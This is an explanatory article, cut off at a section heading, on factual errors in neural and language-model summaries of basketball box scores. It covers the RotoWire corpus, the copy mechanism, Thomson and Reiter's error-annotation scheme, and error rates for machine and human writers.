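# Factual errors in neural data-to-text generation: wrong numbers and wrong players in summaries of sports tables

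## From a box score to a written game summary

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of text from structured data such as tables. Programs that do this turn numerical weather predictions into forecasts, hospital measurements into notes for clinicians, and match statistics into game reports. For decades developers wrote the rules for these programs by hand. More recently many researchers have turned to neural networks, which learn the task from examples, and since 2017 basketball reports have been one of their standard tests. The networks write fluently, but they also get numbers wrong, credit statistics to the wrong player, and make claims that the table does not support. Even rare errors matter, because users come to trust a system slowly and lose that trust quickly once it gets facts wrong, as Reiter (2021), in *INLG*, reported from a panel of commercial developers.

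### The task and the RotoWire corpus

The input for a basketball summary is a box score, the table of player and team statistics for one game, usually together with a line score, which gives each team's points by quarter. The output is a report of a few hundred words. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, defined the task in the form that most later work uses. They contrasted it with machine translation, because a translator has to render the whole source sentence, while the writer of a game report leaves out nearly everything in the table and must state the rest correctly. Older systems decided what to say and how to say it in separate modules. A neural network trained to produce text from tables does both at once, so when a sentence is wrong, it can be hard to tell which step failed.

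For training and testing, Wiseman and colleagues assembled RotoWire, a corpus of 4,853 professionally written summaries aimed at fantasy-basketball players. The summaries cover National Basketball Association (NBA) games played between January 2014 and March 2017, and each comes with its box score and line score. Some games have more than one summary, so there are slightly fewer games than summaries. In *SportSett:Basketball*, Thomson, Reiter and Sripada (2020) later found that some of these games had summaries in both the training and test data, so researchers were testing systems on tables used to train them.

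The average summary has 337 words, and the average game has 628 records. A record is one fact in the input, with three parts: an entity (a player or a team), a type (the kind of statistic) and a value. Wiseman and colleagues write these as *r.e*, *r.t* and *r.m*. If Nikola Vučević scored 25 points, then *r.e* is Nikola Vučević, *r.t* is points and *r.m* is 25, or (Vučević, points, 25) for short. RotoWire has 39 record types, of which 24 describe players (such as minutes, points, rebounds, and shots made and attempted, as well as first name, surname and city) and 15 describe teams.

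In 2017, those figures were a large increase over earlier datasets. In WeatherGov, a popular earlier corpus of weather forecasts, a text averaged 29 words and drew on 191 records. WikiBio, which pairs Wikipedia fact boxes with opening sentences, had far more examples, but only about 20 records and 26 words in each.

It is difficult to measure how few of the 628 records a writer uses. Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2019), in *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation*, used a program that extracts table facts from text and found an average of 17 in a human summary. This is an undercount because such programs miss facts. The first one recovered only about 60% of the facts it should have found, and Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, raised this to about 80% by fixing a bug that made it skip numbers spelled out as words.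 For the game described below, a hand count gives 40 records in the human summary, or about one in sixteen of an average table. Unlike the value in a cell, the choice of records is partly a matter of taste, because two reporters can describe the same game differently and both be right.

### Orlando at Detroit, 17 November 2014

The example throughout is the Orlando Magic's 107–93 win at the Detroit Pistons. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) prints statistics for seven of the players and totals for both teams. A full box score has about 24 players.

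| | Starter | FG | 3P | FT | REB | AST | STL | BLK | TOV | PTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orlando Magic** | | | | | | | | | | |
| Tobias Harris | yes | 10–17 | 3–6 | 1–2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Nikola Vučević | yes | 10–18 | 0–0 | 5–5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Victor Oladipo | yes | 3–5 | 1–1 | 4–5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Evan Fournier | yes | 5–13 | 3–6 | 1–2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
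| Channing Frye | yes | 4–6 | 4–6 | 0–0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Team total | | 41–79 | 13–26 | 12–15 | 39 | 33 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 107 |
| **Detroit Pistons** | | | | | | | | | | |
| Andre Drummond | yes | 5–12 | 0–0 | 2–4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Caron Butler | no | 5–11 | 3–5 | 7–7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Team total | | 32–80 | 11–24 | 18–24 | 41 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 93 |

FG stands for field goals (all shots from open play), 3P for field goals taken from beyond the three-point line, and FT for free throws (unopposed penalty shots). Each pair of numbers gives shots made, then shots attempted, which are separate records in the data. The other columns give rebounds (REB), assists (AST), steals (STL), blocks (BLK), turnovers (TOV) and points (PTS). A field goal is worth two points, or three from beyond the line, and a free throw is worth one. Vučević made ten field goals, none from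 beyond the line, and five free throws, so he scored 25 points.

The same numbers recur throughout this excerpt. The number 14 appears as Vučević's rebounds, Fournier's points and Detroit's turnovers, and 5 appears twelve times. A number in a summary is correct only if it is paired with the right player and statistic.

The human report follows the order that Puduppully and colleagues describe as typical of these summaries: the result, the notable performances, then the next fixtures. Its first sentence reports that Orlando "took down the Detroit Pistons (3-8) 107-93 on the road", and gives Orlando's record of five wins and seven losses, the arena and the evening. A later sentence begins "Each of the five starters managed to put up double-digit points" and then describes Vučević's "impressive double-double", with his 25 points, shooting figures, 14 rebounds and three assists. A double-double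 means ten or more in exactly two of five categories (points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks).

Both sentences include information that is not copied directly from the table. No cell holds "double-double" or "each of the five starters", so the reporter had to compare several cells with ten to reach those conclusions. The arena, the Palace of Auburn Hills, is not in RotoWire's data, since none of the 39 record types covers the stadium or the next opponent. A network trained on such reports learns to produce all these kinds of sentences, whether or not its input contains the necessary information.

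### How a neural generator writes

Neural generators handle text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or numbers. The early RotoWire models used mostly whole words, from a vocabulary of about 11,300. These models had two parts, an encoder for the table and a decoder for the text.

The encoder turns each record into a vector, a list of numbers. In Wiseman and colleagues' model, the entity, type, value and home-or-away marker each have a vector of 600 numbers, and a small network merges the four into one vector of the same length. Training adjusts all these numbers. The model therefore learns a pattern for the value 25, much as it does for a word, and has no built-in arithmetic to relate 25 to 24 or 26.

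The decoder writes one token at a time. At step *t* it holds a vector **d**ₜ, its hidden state, which summarises the words so far. Suppose the text has reached "Nikola Vučević scored". The program compares **d**ₜ with the vector **r**ⱼ of every record *j* and computes a score *s*ₜ,ⱼ for how well the two match. In the simplest version the score is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A function named softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

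$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,j})}{\sum_{k=1}^{J} \exp(s_{t,k})}$$

Here *J* is the number of records. The attention weight α is the share of the total attention that one record receives, and the shares sum to one. In a toy case with three records, where (Vučević, points, 25) scores 3, (Harris, points, 24) scores 2 and (Vučević, rebounds, 14) scores 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The exponential is always positive, so even a poor match gets some weight.

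Next the program multiplies each record's vector by its weight and adds the results. The decoder therefore receives a blend, here two-thirds Vučević's points and about a quarter Harris's. It combines this blend with its hidden state, and a second softmax, over the vocabulary, gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks a likely token, appends it to the text, updates the hidden state and repeats the process. In practice it often uses beam search, which keeps several partial texts and returns the most probable one at the end.

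During training, the model sees thousands of tables with their human-written summaries, and its parameters are adjusted to make each actual next word more probable. This basic objective does not involve comparing finished sentences with the table. If the reporter wrote "scored 24", training penalizes the model for preferring "25" to "24", but the penalty is of the same kind as for preferring "tallied" to "scored".

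### From templates to prompted language models

The oldest approach needs no training. A template system is a set of sentences with gaps, which a program fills from the table. Wiseman and colleagues built one to compare with their networks. It writes an opening sentence with the result, one sentence for each of the six highest scorers, and a closing line. For Vučević it would print "Nikola Vučević scored 25 points (10-18 FG, 0-0 3PT, 5-5 FT) to go with 14 rebounds." Every figure is right because the program looks it up by name. The textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2025) describes rule-based systems as especially common in data-to-text work, with the advantage that developers control exactly what the system does and can test and audit it. According to Thomson and colleagues, a factual error in such a system is a bug in the code or a mistake in the source data.

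That guarantee only covers what the developers wrote, though. The closing line in the 2017 templates always has one team hosting the Dallas Mavericks next and the other visiting the Bulls, whatever the real schedule. The prose is also monotonous. Puduppully and colleagues had crowdworkers choose the best and worst summaries for coherence. On a scale from −100 to +100, the templates scored −4.89 and the human reports scored 16. Good rules can do better, but they take a long time to write, which is a large part of why researchers tried to learn the task from data.

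The 2017 copy model, also by Wiseman and colleagues, adds a copy mechanism to the encoder and decoder described above, which lets the model copy a value directly from a record instead of generating a word from the vocabulary. The model learned sportswriters' phrases, such as "19 percent from deep" for poor three-point shooting. In the same sample text, it also wrote that the Houston Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets, 49–49.

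Two later models changed different parts of the architecture. The planning model of Puduppully and colleagues (2019) first produces a content plan, an ordered list of the records to mention, and then generates the text from that plan. The hierarchical encoder of Rebuffel and colleagues (2020) groups the records by player or team before the decoder attends to them, whereas earlier encoders treated the table as one long list. Reiter and Thomson (2020), in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*, chose these two models and the 2017 copy model for a competition in finding factual errors, partly because each had changed the neural architecture in a different way. They wanted texts with many mistakes and were not looking for the best system available.

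Most current work uses large language models, general-purpose networks trained on large amounts of text. A user gives the model the table as text, with an instruction to write a summary. This requires no corpus of game reports, which helps in sports where few exist. Chiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Text*, could collect reports for only 58 badminton matches, too few to train an older kind of model. For basketball, they gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, tables from RotoWire-FG, an enlarged and cleaned version of RotoWire, as comma-separated text. In the simplest condition, the model wrote the whole report in one step. In their own method, it first split the tables into smaller ones, wrote a short passage on each and then merged the passages.

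Large language models read the names, column headings and values as tokens in one long sequence, rather than as structured records passed to a separate encoder. The tokens of the summary join the same sequence as the model writes them. Attention still uses the softmax above, but the model applies it many times, in many layers, across every earlier token. The model has to work out from the layout which number belongs to which player.

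These models also accept far longer inputs, so they can work from play-by-play data, a time-ordered list of every event in a game that is richer than the box score. One entry might record that LeBron James made a three-point jump shot from 25 feet with 2:13 left in overtime, putting the Los Angeles Lakers ahead 127–125. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, gave complete logs, each with over 450 rows and 13 columns, to two openly available models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The log of one game came to about 13,000 tokens as plain descriptions, 28,000 as a table and between 70,000 and 80,000 in JSON, a nested format that labels every value. The models had to turn each log into a summary of 450 to 500 words.

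A play-by-play log records the order of events, which a box score lacks, so a model can in principle describe a comeback or a decisive shot. But the model may have to add up a player's total from entries scattered over the whole game. Most single plays are also not worth mentioning. A basketball game often has 75 or more scoring plays, and human summaries usually skip them unless they came at or near the end of a period.

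Basketball is no longer the only sport used. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) included ice hockey summaries among five quite different tasks, with inputs of only about 335 tokens per game. They compared prompted models with models further trained on other data-to-text material, and with small models trained on texts written by a larger model. The largest models they used to write texts were GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B, all from 2025. Chiang and colleagues and Sundararajan and colleagues also used models from before 2026 to write the summaries, so all three sets of results are for systems at least a generation behind the best now available.

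## What counts as a factual error, and how many there are

To explain or reduce these errors, researchers first need a way to count them. Human evaluators usually rate a whole text on a scale or choose the more accurate of two texts. For basketball, Wiseman and colleagues showed people single sentences and asked how many facts the game data supported and how many it contradicted. These methods are little help to a developer when a 300-word report contains twenty separate mistakes. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, proposed span annotation, in which people who know the sport mark the exact words that are wrong and give each marked span a category.

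### The six categories

The scheme has four main categories and two for the remainder:

- A Number error is a wrong figure, in digits or in words. It includes "a" or "an" where the word means one.
- A Name error is a wrong person, place, organisation or day of the week.
- A Word error is any other wrong word or phrase.
- A Context error is a phrase that is literally true but leads the reader to a false conclusion because of where it stands.
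- A Not checkable statement is one that annotators have no means of checking, or no time to check.
- Other is a last resort, mostly for nonsense.

Thomson and Reiter kept the categories simple because some of their annotators had struggled to understand finer linguistic ones, such as "incorrect referring expression".

Their worked example is a five-sentence passage, containing twelve errors, about the Memphis Grizzlies' win over the Phoenix Suns on 5 November 2014. They assembled it from the output of several systems and adjusted it by hand to keep it simple. According to the passage, the Grizzlies (5–2) won 102–91 on Monday at the Talking Stick Resort Arena, after a strong first half in which they outscored the Suns 59–42. The passage also states that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points, that Isaiah Thomas added 15 and is averaging 19 for the season, and that the Suns next play the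 Boston Celtics on the road.

| Words in the passage | Category | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (in "5–2") | Number | 0: Memphis had not lost a game |
| Monday | Name | Wednesday |
| Talking Stick Resort Arena | Name | US Airways Center |
| strong | Word | Memphis did not play well in the first half |
| out-scored | Word | Phoenix scored more in the first half |
| 59 | Number | 46 |
| 42 | Number | 52 |
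| leading | Word | Mike Conley led Memphis, with 24 points |
| Isaiah Thomas added | Context | Thomas played for Phoenix |
| averaging 19 points | Not checkable | Sources give averages for a game or a season, not up to a given date |
| on the road | Word | Phoenix played at home |
| Boston Celtics | Name | Sacramento Kings |

Four of the twelve errors are in the sentence about the first half: the two scores and the words "out-scored" and "strong". Each counts separately, although all four come from one mistake about which team was ahead at half-time.

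Thomas did score 15 points, but he played for Phoenix. The previous sentence is about the Grizzlies' leading scorer, so "added" makes Thomas sound like a Grizzlies player. Checking his sentence alone against the box score would not reveal the error, so the annotator has to read the two sentences together.

The Not checkable category covers statements that nobody outside the team can check, such as what a player was worried about, and statements that would take too much work to check. A season average is a matter of record, but working it out for a given date means going through every earlier game, and Thomson and Reiter told annotators to look at no more than four previous games. Logic alone can sometimes show that a claim about earlier games is false. For example, a team that has lost its last five games cannot have won four of its last eight. A Not checkable statement could be true, but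 Thomson and colleagues report that in neural texts such statements were almost always false, probably because the systems had no data on which to base them.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Thomson and Reiter's annotators check a word such as "Monday" against what happened, so they measure accuracy, which is whether a statement is true in the real world. The alternative is to measure fidelity, which is whether a statement can be derived from the input data.

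Fidelity to the input and accuracy about the game usually agree. In Thomson and Reiter's example of a disagreement, the input records that the Memphis Grizzlies were the home team, but not where the game took place. A network could learn from human reports to write that the teams met in Memphis. This would usually be true, but a few NBA "home" games take place elsewhere, for instance in the league's Global Games. "In Memphis" is always a fidelity error, because no record contains the location, but it is an accuracy error only in the rare case where the teams played in another city.

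Thomson and Reiter chose accuracy partly because they think it is closer to what users want. Thomson and colleagues add that a written summary is worth having, when the reader could just look at the table, largely because it includes conclusions that are very likely but not certain. A medical writer might add "probably" to such a conclusion, but sports reporters rarely do, and a fidelity rule would penalise every such inference. Accuracy is also easier to check, because annotators who follow basketball can rely on what they know and on the websites they normally use, without asking whether a particular system had a particular fact. It is also not always clear what counts as the input. Some basketball systems receive data from earlier games and others do not, and a system that draws on databases, free text or the internet has no fixed input to check against.

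*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, a 2022 review, defines faithfulness as consistency with the source and factuality as agreement with world knowledge. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries written by language models, counts unfaithful statements as errors even when they are true. For example, if the source passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. Similarly, if a box score credited an assist to the wrong player, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake, and the fault would lie with the data. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, argues that failures of faithfulness and factuality need different remedies and should therefore be measured separately.

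Fidelity also matters in data-to-text work because an accuracy count treats lucky guesses as correct. The systems that Thomson and Reiter tested had no fixture list. If one of them correctly guesses the Suns' next opponent, an accuracy count records no error, even though the input didn't support the claim and the next guess will probably be wrong.

Song and colleagues therefore judge texts against the input alone. Their categories are Incorrect, Not checkable, Misleading and Other, and they treat a high Not checkable count as a sign of hallucination. Sundararajan and colleagues' adaptation of the basketball scheme falls between the two approaches. They mark "third straight victory" as Not checkable because the data for that one game cannot confirm it, even though other records could.

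Accuracy is the better measure for deciding whether to trust a published report, but fidelity is more useful for working out why a network wrote a sentence, because it separates claims the input supports from those it doesn't. The error counts for the older basketball systems all use accuracy. They would probably be somewhat higher under fidelity, but not much, because those systems' unsupported claims were usually false and so were already counted as errors.

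### One sentence, several possible corrections

Even with a clear standard of truth, annotators can disagree about what the error is. Suppose a summary contains the sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds", but Williams had 14 points and one rebound, while Solomon Hill had 30 and six. An annotator could correct both figures and count two Number errors, or replace Williams with Hill and count one Name error. Thomson and Reiter ask for the smallest number of errors, so this counts as one Name error.

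This rule determines how many errors to count, but not what went wrong inside the network. The model may have produced the wrong name for Hill's figures or the wrong figures after Williams's name, and the sentence would be the same either way. Thomson and colleagues point out that many systems output nothing an annotator could use to work out who a sentence was meant to be about. They expect that even the attention weights would at best show the model's focus moving between the two players' records.

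Some sentences have two corrections of equal length. "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" becomes true if the annotator changes either the team to the 76ers or the player to Josh Richardson. The majority of the three annotators decides between such corrections.

A much messier sentence comes from a summary of Toronto's game at Miami on 11 April 2015. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, printed all three annotators' versions of it. It begins "The only other Raptor to reach double figures in points was Dwyane Dragic" and then gives his statistics as a substitute. Nobody of that name played in the game. The players he most resembles are Goran Dragić of the Miami Heat and Lou Williams of the Toronto Raptors.

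| | In the sentence | Goran Dragić | Lou Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 22 | 22 | 29 |
| Field goals | 9–17 | 8–16 | 9–18 |
| Three-pointers | 3–7 | 3–7 | 4–7 |
| Free throws | 3–3 | 3–3 | 7–7 |
| Rebounds | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Assists | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Two annotators decided that the sentence was about Dragić. They corrected the first name, "Raptor", "only other" and "bench" (because Dragić had started the game), and three figures, for a total of seven errors. The third annotator decided that it was about Williams. That saved the word "Raptor", but seven of the nine figures were now wrong, and the total came to nine errors. (The statistics that Thomson and colleagues print for this game list Dragić as a substitute, although their discussion has him starting.)

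The first reading was chosen because it had both the majority and the smaller total. The figures also support it, since six of the nine match Dragić and only two match Williams. The sentence is also internally inconsistent, because nine field goals, including three three-pointers, and three free throws would make 24 points, not 22. Still, Thomson and colleagues doubt that either version is simply correct, because the third annotator's corrections changed fewer characters. They also note that annotators cannot easily search every possible set of corrections for the smallest.

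Vague words can also make it unclear whether a statement is an error. If one player has 25 points and no rebounds or assists, and a teammate has 22 points, ten rebounds and ten assists, the first led the team in scoring but the second arguably had the better game. A reporter could reasonably write that either of them "led". In practice, all three annotators rejected most of the uses of "led" that were marked as errors. Annotators can also agree that a statement is wrong but disagree about how many errors it contains. When a summary said that a player "led the bench", but he had started and played badly, some annotators counted one error and others counted two.

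Annotators disagreed on whether the Milwaukee Bucks' frontcourt "did most of the damage" in one game because they had learned different definitions of "frontcourt". Some take it to mean three players (the centre and both forwards) and others only two (the centre and the power forward). Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped it. It did not always help, because an annotator who already has a definition in mind may not look the word up.

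Because of cases like these, Sundararajan and colleagues split the Word category in two. Word-objective errors are checkable, such as calling a turnover a rebound. Word-subjective errors are opinions with no basis in the data, such as "pivotal moment" or "flashes of brilliance". The researchers record these but acknowledge that they are not really factual errors.

A few sentences do not fit the scheme. One early system wrote that Markieff Morris had "swatted away late in the fourth quarter" to give his team "a commanding Game 1 loss". The same sentence gave the Suns a 118–0 record in a playoff series, although the game was not a playoff game. Annotators struggled to say which words were wrong. Thomson and Reiter considered adding a category for nonsense but found it hard to define.

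An error total depends on how errors are counted. *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* (Thomson and Reiter, 2022) gives an artificial example of two sentences with five wrong tokens each. One has five wrong figures in a player's shooting statistics, which count as five errors, while the other has the wrong phrase "second half of a back-to-back", which counts as one. Totals also don't reflect severity. If a player had nine rebounds, writing ten is a worse mistake than writing eight, because ten can wrongly credit the player with a double-double.

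### The annotation protocol and its reliability

Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted only workers in the United States with a bachelor's degree and Amazon's "Masters" status, which marks reliable workers. Each applicant first had to find at least 14 of the 20 errors that the researchers had marked in a text. The researchers did not set the threshold higher because some errors are matters of opinion, such as whether a team "dominated". Eighteen people took the test. Ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and four passed. Three of those four took the job and checked every machine-written text in the study.

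Each annotator received the summary as a Word document, with four pages of instructions and links to a website of basketball statistics. They highlighted the errors and listed a category and a correction for each. A researcher then acted as curator, comparing the three versions and keeping the errors that at least two annotators had found. Where two annotators had marked the same problem in different ways, as in the Williams–Hill case, the curator kept the simpler version. Thomson and Reiter call the result the Gold Standard Mistake List.

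Each annotator took 20 to 30 minutes to check one text. Each was paid $8 a text, or roughly $20 an hour. With Amazon's fees and screening, the total came to about $30 a text, not counting the curator's time, which Thomson and Reiter put at 30 minutes. They also tried five annotators, which cost more and made little difference to the results.

Thomson and colleagues later asked four people to check how reliable the list was. It contained 1,836 errors from 90 texts. For 1,040 of these, all three annotators had marked exactly the same words and chosen the same category, so the researchers assumed they were valid. The reviewers checked the other 796 and rejected or split evenly on only 37, which left about 98% of the list in place.

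Thomson and colleagues then measured each annotator against the corrected list:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Single annotators | 0.82–0.87 | 0.92–0.98 |
| Any pair, counting errors that either found | 0.96–0.98 | – |
| Any pair, counting only errors that both marked identically | 0.68–0.74 | above 0.98 |

Recall is the share of the listed errors that an annotator found, and precision is the share of an annotator's marks that reviewers accepted as errors. One careful reader rarely marks anything that is not an error but misses between one in eight and one in five of the errors, while two readers together find nearly all of them.

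These figures are probably a little too high. Three of the four reviewers were the original annotators, although the researchers did not remind them how they had first marked each error. The list also left out any error that all three annotators missed, so such errors did not lower anyone's recall.

Agreement also depends heavily on the kind of error. For their 2025 study, Sundararajan and colleagues had a second annotator check nine of 180 summaries. The two annotators agreed on 96% of Number errors, 57% of Word-objective errors and only 31% of Word-subjective errors, though that last group had just 13 errors. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern with their fidelity categories. Their three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 for Incorrect facts (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but agreed far less on Not checkable and Misleading statements.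 Wrong numbers can therefore be counted fairly reliably, while the count of misleading or opinionated phrases depends much more on who does the counting.

### Errors in 90 machine-written summaries

Thomson and Reiter applied the protocol to 30 texts each from the 2017 copy model, the 2019 planning model and the 2020 hierarchical encoder. They left out games in the systems' training data, because a network tends to reproduce the human report it has memorised for such a game, which makes its text look as accurate as a person's. The table gives the average number of errors per text after the review, as reported by Thomson and colleagues, and includes human-written summaries for comparison.

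| | Texts | Number | Name | Word | Context | Not checkable | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy model (2017) | 30 | 10.33 | 6.50 | 6.30 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.00 | 24.33 |
| Planning model (2019) | 30 | 7.50 | 5.67 | 4.37 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 18.80 |
| Hierarchical encoder (2020) | 30 | 4.67 | 5.53 | 4.63 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 16.83 |
| Human writers | 40 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 3.25 | 0.03 | 4.83 |

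The first 21 of these texts averaged 289 words and about 20 errors, or roughly one error every 15 words. Every text in the whole set had errors, and few had under ten. Thomson and Reiter estimated in 2020 that publishable sports stories would need to average less than one error each, and preferably 0.1.

These figures are historical. For two language models released in 2024, Sundararajan and colleagues counted about four errors per 100 words, using much longer inputs and their own version of the error categories.

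Number errors fell by more than half between the copy model of 2017 and the hierarchical encoder of 2020, which accounts for about three-quarters of the drop in total errors. Name errors barely changed, while context errors rose from one in every six texts to more than one per text. Thomson and Reiter suggest that the hierarchical encoder may have learned to attach statistics to the right player in a way that made it worse at putting players in a sensible order.

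The ranking of the three systems is less secure than the table suggests, because each system wrote about different games. Comparing the three rounds in which the researchers collected the texts (July 2020, January 2021 and March 2021) gives a rough check. The averages over all three systems were very stable, at 19.6, 20.6 and 20.7 errors per text, but those for single systems were less stable. In the first round the planning model made slightly more errors than the copy model (21.9 against 21.6), and in the second the hierarchical encoder made slightly more than the planning model (18.4 against 17.8). Thomson and Reiter point out that with so few texts per system, one summary with 50 or more errors can shift an average noticeably.

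They also published a breakdown of the errors in the 60 texts from the first two rounds by the kind of word involved, listing everything that occurred at least 20 times. These texts became training data for a competition in detecting errors.

| What was wrong | Category | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Number in digits | Number | 270 |
| Team name | Name | 162 |
| Number in words | Number | 130 |
| Day of the week | Name | 128 |
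| Player mentioned in a misleading context | Context | 50 |
| "Led" | Word | 40 |
| "A" or "an" meaning one | Number | 34 |
| Ordinal, such as "third" | Number | 26 |
| "Double-double" | Word | 23 |
| Player name | Name | 21 |

Wrong numbers are the most common error, as one would expect in texts with so many figures. Thomson and Reiter found many errors in numbers that the system should have copied from the table and many in numbers that it would have had to calculate, but they did not count the two kinds separately.

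The low rank of player names is more surprising. Teams and weekdays make up 290 of the 317 Name errors, many of them in sentences about the next game. Wrong players account for only 21, but this count understates how often the systems confused one player with another. Another 50 cases are counted as Context errors, usually because the text implied that someone played for the wrong team. More may be counted as Number errors. If a summary says only that Williams scored 30 points, an annotator would naturally correct the figure, and would notice that the 30 points were Hill's only by checking the other players' statistics.

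The 334 word errors are spread much more widely, with only "led" and "double-double" coming up 20 times or more. A programmer could define "double-double" exactly in a line or two of code, but the networks had not reliably learned the definition from thousands of examples.

Thomson and Reiter also looked at where in each summary the errors occurred. Each new word depends partly on the earlier ones, so one mistake might lead to others and make errors more common towards the end. Thomson and Reiter divided each summary into ten equal parts and counted the errors that began in each. Name errors rose sharply in the last part, where the next-game sentences usually are. Number errors did not rise, and the remaining categories followed much the same pattern. The texts from these three systems, which were about 300 words long, therefore show no sign that mistakes accumulate as the text goes on. The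 result does not directly show what happens in longer texts or with longer inputs.

### Errors by human writers

RotoWire's own reports contain mistakes too. Thomson and colleagues checked 40 of these reports using almost the same protocol, with three people annotating each one. They expected to find very few errors and worried that annotators would stop paying attention, so they planted 355 of their own. Each planted error swapped a player for a teammate, changed a number by up to 30%, or replaced a word such as "win" with its opposite. Annotators found 94% of the planted errors.

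They also found 63 real errors, or 1.58 per text. That is about a tenth of the rate for the best of the three neural systems, but still above the limit of one error per story that Thomson and Reiter had suggested for publication. More than half were wrong numbers. In a report on the Charlotte Hornets and the Indiana Pacers, the writer said that Nicolas Batum played 43 minutes when he had played 34, and called Kemba Walker's 28 points a "game-high" a few sentences before reporting that Paul George scored 36. Other writers seem to have copied a figure from the next row or column of the table. Some of the 63 are differences of opinion. One reporter called the Pacers "desperate", and the annotators thought it was too early in the season for that.

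Human reports also contained 3.25 Not checkable statements each, about three times as many as the neural texts. The human writers had watched games, talked to people and followed teams for years, so they could report things no box score contains, and many of these statements are probably true. The figure of 1.58, which excludes them, is therefore a better comparison with the machines than 4.83. A system that avoided all such statements would make fewer errors, but Thomson and colleagues note that it would also leave out some of the insights people read these reports for.

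People and language models may make different kinds of factual errors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, classified the errors in 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Of 79 number errors, 26 involved a wrong number of digits or a wrong unit or period, such as two tons for 20,000 tons, or a price per barrel that should have been per gallon. They applied the same categories to 620 false answers from two collections of language-model errors, and hardly any involved a slip of that kind. The models' wrong numbers mostly had the same number of digits as the right ones, and their wrong names were mostly of the same type, such as one former prime minister for another. The comparison is loose because newspapers correct only the errors somebody notices, and 375 of the 620 false answers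 came from a collection in which researchers had prompted the model to make things up.

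## Copying a number from the wrong cell

Many of the wrong numbers Thomson and Reiter found in neural summaries were ones the system only had to copy from the table. The 2017 model's copy mechanism can output only values that are in the table, but it may take them from the wrong cell.

### The switch between copying and generating

At every step, the model of Wiseman and colleagues has two routes to the next token. It can generate a word from its vocabulary, or it can copy the value of a record. A variable $z_t$ stands for the route, with 1 for copying and 0 for generating. Both routes can lead to the same token, so the model adds their probabilities:

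$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, S) = p(y_t, z_t{=}1 \mid y_{<t}, S) + p(y_t, z_t{=}0 \mid y_{<t}, S)$$

Here $y_t$ is the next token, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $S$ is the set of records. The vocabulary includes common numbers, so the model can generate "25" without copying it from the cell for Vučević's points. The generating route has its own attention to the table, but its output isn't tied to a single cell.

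Wiseman and colleagues compared two ways of computing these probabilities. The joint copy model scores all the records and all the vocabulary words, then turns the scores into probabilities together:

$$p(y_t, z_t \mid y_{<t}, S) \propto \begin{cases} \mathrm{copy}(y_t, y_{<t}, S) & z_t = 1,\ y_t \in S \\ 0 & z_t = 1,\ y_t \notin S \\ \mathrm{gen}(y_t, y_{<t}, S) & z_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

The middle line means that the model cannot copy a value the table does not contain. The sign ∝ ("proportional to") means that the program divides each score by the sum of all the scores, so a higher score for one record or word leaves a smaller share for the others.

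The conditional copy model separates the choice of route from the choice of token:

$$p(y_t, z_t \mid y_{<t}, S) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{copy}}(y_t \mid z_t, y_{<t}, S)\; p(z_t \mid y_{<t}, S) & z_t = 1 \\ p_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid z_t, y_{<t}, S)\; p(z_t \mid y_{<t}, S) & z_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

A small network takes the decoder's hidden state and an average of all the record vectors, and computes the probability of copying. Separate softmaxes then cover the records and the vocabulary.

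In the earlier toy case, after "Nikola Vučević scored", the records (Vučević, points, 25), (Harris, points, 24) and (Vučević, rebounds, 14) have scores of 3, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. In a joint model, if the exponentials of the vocabulary words' scores add up to 30, the probability of copying "25" is 0.33 and that of copying "24" is 0.12. If training lowers the vocabulary words' scores until their exponentials add up to 3, the probability of "25" rises to 0.61, which reduces the training loss, but the probability of "24" also rises, to 0.22. The model now predicts more reliably that a number comes next, but it hasn't improved at telling Vučević's points from Harris's.

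In the conditional model, that kind of improvement affects only the switch. The copy part gives "25" a probability of 0.67 among the three records, which can rise only if the probability of the other two falls, so training directly teaches the model to choose the right record. Training the joint model also lowers the score of "24", but by less, because part of the adjustment goes to the vocabulary words.

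### Eleven cells with the same number

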